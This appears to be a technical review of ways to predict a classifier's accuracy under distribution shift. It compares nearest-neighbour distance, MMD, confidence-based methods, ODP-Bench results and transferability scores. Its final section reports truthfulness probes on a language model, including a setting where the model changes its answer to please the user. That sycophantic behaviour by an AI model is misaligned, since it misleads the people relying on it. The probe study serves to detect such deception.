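Nearest-neighbour distance is one of many measures that might predict how a model will perform on new data. The alternatives differ most in what they require. Some need only unlabelled inputs, some also need the evaluated model's outputs, and some need labels for part of the new data.

### Other distances between unlabelled datasets

Four common alternatives use the same information as nearest-neighbour distance: a set of training embeddings and a set of new ones.

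| Measure | How it compares the two sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | average similarity within and between the sets | can level off once the sets are far apart |
| Fréchet distance | means and covariances only | zero for different sets with the same mean and covariance |
| Wasserstein distance | least average distance for moving one set onto the other | large even if the new data are just a familiar part of the training data |
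| Train-versus-test classifier | accuracy at guessing which set an example came from | can't rise above 100% |

All four can detect a change in the proportions of familiar examples, which nearest-neighbour distance can miss. In the earlier example, where two types of data swapped shares, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.8. The MMD is 0.71 with a common measure of similarity, $e^{-d^2/2}$ for two points at distance $d$.

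Nearest-neighbour distance distinguishes large shifts better than MMD does. Suppose all the training examples lie at one point and all the new ones at another, $d$ away. The nearest-neighbour distance is then $d$. With the same similarity function, MMD is $\sqrt{2-2e^{-d^2/2}}$, which is 0.89 at $d=1$ and 1.41 at both $d=5$ and $d=50$. A wider similarity function would separate $d=5$ from $d=50$, but MMD would then be close to 0 at $d=1$.

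The best predictor of performance seems to depend on the data. In the neuron experiments by Madan and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance predicted performance better than MMD or a train-versus-test classifier did. For AI-text detectors, larger Fréchet and Wasserstein distances were associated with smaller drops in performance, the opposite of what a useful predictor would show.

### The two pentagons

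Vashist and colleagues use two pentagons to show how other measures can miss a difference between two sets. They test the Fréchet distance as well as precision and recall, which are standard measures for generated images. Precision is the share of new points that fall inside at least one of a set of balls. Each ball is centred on a reference point and extends to that point's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Recall is calculated the same way with the two sets swapped.

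In the pentagon example, the Fréchet distance between the two sets is 0 and precision and recall are both 1, even though the sets differ. The nearest-neighbour distance is above 0.

The corners of two regular pentagons show how these measures can differ. Both pentagons have the same centre, with corners at distance 1 from it, but one is rotated by 36 degrees. The two sets of corners have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. Neighbouring corners of one pentagon are 1.18 apart, so at $k=1$ the ball around each of its corners has a radius of 1.18. The nearest-neighbour distance from the other pentagon's corners to these is only 0.62, so they all fall inside the balls.

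However, a distance above 0 is evidence of a shift only if it exceeds the in-distribution baseline. In this version, each corner is 1.18 from the nearest other corner of its own pentagon. If that is the baseline, the distance of 0.62 would suggest no shift.

In a more convincing test, Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs and compared the results with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00, while the nearest-neighbour distance rose steadily from 31.38 to 34.96. A point can move a long way inside a large ball without changing precision or recall, but its nearest-neighbour distance changes at once. The test didn't measure whether the noise made any classifier less accurate.

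### Confidence and agreement between models

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. Several methods predict accuracy from confidence or from other features of the model's outputs:

- **Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC)** sets a threshold on labelled in-distribution data so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of examples above the threshold.
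- **Difference of Confidences (DoC)** uses the fall in average confidence as the predicted fall in accuracy.
- **Agreement** methods compare models trained separately, for example with different random seeds. The simplest version uses the share of examples on which two models agree as the predicted accuracy.
- **Confidence Optimal Transport (COT)** predicts the error from the Wasserstein distance between the model's predicted class probabilities on new data and the true labels of held-out data.

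These methods can detect harmful shifts that leave the nearest-neighbour distance at zero. In the two-type example, the model was right on 98% of type A and 60% of type B. If its confidence matches those rates, its average confidence on the new data is 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.8%, which equals its accuracy on that data.

Confidence-based methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) points out that confidence becomes less reliable far from the training data, so these methods tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts. Methods based on agreement between two models fail when both make the same mistake. Distance can flag such inputs however confident the models are. None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, because it changes neither the inputs nor the model's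 outputs.

### ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting performance on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. None of the methods uses the nearest-neighbour distance between new and training data. One has a similar name, "neighborhood invariance", but it checks whether a model gives the same answer to slightly altered copies of an input.

For each dataset, the benchmark uses the Spearman correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. It therefore tests whether a method can rank many models on one dataset, which a distance computed with one fixed embedding can't do. Most tests of nearest-neighbour distance instead check whether it can predict which of several datasets will be hardest for one model.

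The table gives average correlations for three kinds of shift, calculated from the published results for each dataset. Synthetic corruptions are effects such as added noise or blur. In the three subgroup datasets, the new data come from the group on which models do worst, such as blond men in a set of celebrity photographs.

| Method | 4 corruption datasets | 22 other datasets | 3 subgroup datasets |
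|---|---|---|---|
| COT with a threshold | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.85 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| ATC | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| COT | 0.76 | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.75 | 0.59 | −0.32 |
| Nuclear norm (confidence and variety of predictions) | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DoC | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Matrix norm (size of the model's outputs) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Dispersion (separation of clusters in the new data) | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
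| Energy score | −0.60 | −0.36 | 0.07 |

Every method with a positive correlation on corruptions did worse on the 22 other datasets. The ranking also changed with the kind of shift. COT with a threshold was best on the first two kinds but almost worst on subgroups, where dispersion came first. Earlier papers used corruptions more often than any other kind of shift, so they probably made the methods look more reliable than they are.

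COT's reversal probably comes from its assumption that the mix of correct labels stays the same. If almost everyone in the new photographs is blond, a good model should answer "blond" almost every time. That moves its predictions away from the mix COT assumes, so COT predicts more errors for the better model. Yu and colleagues instead suggest that models are overconfident on subgroups that contradict a pattern in the training data, such as most blond people being women.

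Performance was easy to predict under some natural shifts. On NICO++, where the backgrounds of photographs change, nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the shift mostly changing the inputs rather than the relation between inputs and answers.

A model's embeddings of its training distribution can also help rank models without new data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers with five architectures and many settings, then tested how well the embeddings worked for classes absent from training. Models whose embeddings of each class effectively occupied fewer dimensions tended to do worse on the new classes, even when the models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy. The pattern also appeared among public ImageNet models, where it predicted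 performance on new datasets more reliably than ImageNet accuracy did.

This kind of measure can differ between models, but it gives each model the same score for every shift. A distance with a fixed embedding can vary from shift to shift, but on any one shift it is the same for all models.

### Adding a distance check to confidence

Roschewitz and Glocker combined the two kinds of evidence. Their method treats a prediction as wrong if the model is unsure or if the input lies too far from the training data. It works as follows:

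1. Take embeddings of the training images from the classifier's last layer before its output.
2. For each held-out in-distribution image, average the Euclidean distances to its 25 nearest training images.
3. Set the distance threshold at the 99th percentile of these averages, so that only 1% of in-distribution images exceed it.
4. Compute the same average for each new image, and count the prediction as correct only if its confidence is above the ATC threshold and its distance is below the distance threshold.

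With $c(x_i)$ for confidence, $a_{25}(x_i)$ for the average distance, and $t_c$ and $t_d$ for the two thresholds, the estimate is

$$\text{estimated accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i)>t_c]\;\mathbf{1}[a_{25}(x_i)<t_d].$$

If 800 of 1,000 new images pass the confidence test and 150 of those are too far away, the estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. A refined version sets a separate distance threshold for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

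Roschewitz and Glocker tested the method on 13 image-classification tasks, using 18 to 259 models for each. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the shifts. The last column is for the refined version.

| Shift | COT | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to a similar newer test set | 5.70 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet to sketches | 4.62 | 6.05 | 3.28 |
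| Tissue images from a new hospital | 3.07 | 6.86 | 4.71 |
| Living things of unfamiliar subtypes | 18.95 | 17.98 | 14.45 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 15.17 | 49.52 | 15.96 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 12.61 | 45.98 | 26.21 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.72 | 7.15 | 9.13 |

The median reduction in error was 30% compared with ATC and 27% compared with COT. The reduction compared with ATC fell to 13% when ATC also used class-specific settings. Adding the check to an agreement method also reduced that method's error by 13%.

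Some of the gain could come just from lowering the estimates, since ATC usually overestimates accuracy and the check can only lower its estimates. But a fixed deduction couldn't explain the results, because the size of the reduction varied widely between datasets. For house numbers, the check must have lowered the estimates by at least 33 points on average to reduce the error from 49.52 to 15.96. For the newer ImageNet test set, it can't have lowered them by more than about 2.5 points. The share of distant images therefore helped predict how much accuracy would fall.

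This is some of the best evidence that nearest-neighbour distance helps to predict performance rather than just detect shift. But the study didn't test an estimate based on distance alone, so it only supports using distance to supplement confidence.

The method has two main weaknesses:

- **The held-out data must be representative.** The wildlife data lacked some species in the held-out set, which led to a poor threshold and a larger error.
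- **Distant inputs may be easy.** On the paintings, cartoons and sketches, the check could reject too many images and produce estimates that were too low. It would also fail on a shift that raises accuracy, like the income data in which Nguyen and colleagues found alarms on every batch.

Nearest-neighbour distance usually worked better in the check than the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. The results changed little with the number of neighbours, and the embeddings didn't need rescaling to length 1.

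The distance check has not become a standard part of comparisons. ODP-Bench includes plain ATC but not the version with the distance check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods share a broader weakness, which is that they rely entirely on the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under shift. It proposes adding guidance from a separate model that performs well on many kinds of data. The distance check addresses only part of this problem, because it adds the training data as evidence but still takes its embeddings from the evaluated model.

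### Withholding predictions for distant inputs

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used embeddings from separate models to decide which predictions to trust. Their method, Embedding Density, withholds a classifier's prediction unless at least $N$ ImageNet training images lie within cosine distance $L$ of the new image.

They tuned $N$ and $L$ on three-quarters of ImageNet-V2, the newer test set that resembles ImageNet, and tested on the remaining quarter and on about 10,000 images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles. The tuning used labels, so the method needs some labelled data beyond the original training set.

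To score the method, they varied the share of images it accepted from 10% to 100% and averaged the resulting gain in accuracy. They then divided this average by the largest possible gain. The table shows the results for one classifier, DeiT-Base, with DINOv2 embeddings. The last row can be calculated from the other two.

| | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 69.6% | 26.9% |
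| Share of the largest possible gain | 0.449 | 0.214 |
| Average accuracy on accepted images | about 83% | about 43% |

The share of the possible gain was less than half as large on ObjectNet, but the gain in percentage points was similar, at about 14 and 16. The gain also varied widely between the three groups of ObjectNet classes. Being close to the training data made a prediction more likely to be right, but on average more than half of the ObjectNet predictions accepted after filtering were still wrong.

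Kazanskii and Kasianov also tested whether the distance could distinguish the new images from ImageNet images. The AUROC was 0.59 for ImageNet-V2, close to chance, and 0.85 for ObjectNet. Distance therefore barely detected the shift on ImageNet-V2, even though it was useful for finding errors there. In the code study by Ievtushenko and colleagues, distance detected shift better than errors, so success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other.

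The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of classifier. For DeiT-Base on ImageNet-V2, the share of the possible gain was 0.449 with DINOv2 but 0.194 with MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier. The best $N$ was 1 for most embeddings but reached 60 for the strongest DINOv2 model.

### Methods that need labels from the new data

Anyone who can label some new data can simply estimate accuracy by labelling a random sample and counting the model's mistakes. With 100 labels, the average error of this estimate is at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the true accuracy. Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check had a larger average error than that on nine of their 15 groups of test data. More complicated methods that use labels should therefore either need very few of them or serve a different purpose.

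*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) compares 23 measures designed to predict which pretrained model will do best on a new task after further training, in over 42,000 experiments. It recommends using each model's embeddings to classify labelled examples of the new task by the labels of their nearest neighbours, and scoring the model by the accuracy of this classification.

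Despite its name, this score measures how well the classes separate from each other, not how far the new data are from the training data. Suppose the new task is to tell cats from dogs. If the cats and dogs form two tight clusters, both 100 units from the training data, the classification is perfect even though the nearest-neighbour distance is 100. If they are mixed together in the middle of the training data, the distance is near zero but the classification is no better than guessing.

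In one comparison with 11 other measures on 12 datasets, the test had the highest correlation on only two. Its average correlation was 0.60, just below the 0.61 of N-LEEP, the best of the other measures. However, the test was more consistent than the others. Its lowest correlation was 0.31, while nine of the other measures had at least one negative correlation.

*TabMF* uses labels differently. Each dataset's vector depends on both inputs and labels, so it can change under a concept shift that no distance between inputs would detect. This may help explain the correlation of 0.933 between *TabMF*'s distance and accuracy drops, but it also means that the new data need labels.

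The study used up to 8,192 labelled rows from each test set, and at least 1,352 rows of shifted data. Even 1,352 labelled rows would be enough to measure a model's accuracy directly to within about 2.7 points, so the result is more useful for comparing shifts between datasets than for forecasting an unknown drop in performance.

The drops also varied widely across the nine tasks. Average accuracy fell by 35 and 28 points on the two hardest, but by only 1.9 to 2.6 points on the three easiest. The correlation also depended on the representation. It was 0.733 for vectors of standard summary statistics and −0.150 for one learned representation.

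### Similar directions in language models

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. A linear probe does this with a single direction in the activation space. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the similarity of two probes' directions predicts how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another.

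One study trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world and facts about fictional stories. These probes generally worked well on one another's data, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both, close to chance. In one, the model changed its answer to please the user. In the other, the user had asked for false statements, so the study counted true statements as lies.

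Ordinary cosine similarity between the probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer performance ($R^2=0.56$). A version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ is the direction of the original probe, $w_B$ the direction of a probe trained on the test domain, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the test activations. The weighting reduces the influence of directions in which the activations hardly vary.

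The similarity formula partly explains the near-perfect fit. It is exactly the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on the test domain, and probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own domains, so its scores nearly match the correct answers. A high similarity therefore means that the first probe's answers are also mostly correct. In effect, the formula measures how closely the first probe agrees with a model that has already learned the new task.

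Training the second probe requires labels from the new domain, and anyone with those labels could test the first probe directly. The similarity between the two probes is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for predicting whether it will.

Unlike a distance, the similarity can be negative, which indicates that a probe will tend to give the wrong answer. This happened with the probe trained on statements made when the user asked for dishonesty. Ying and colleagues report that its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.
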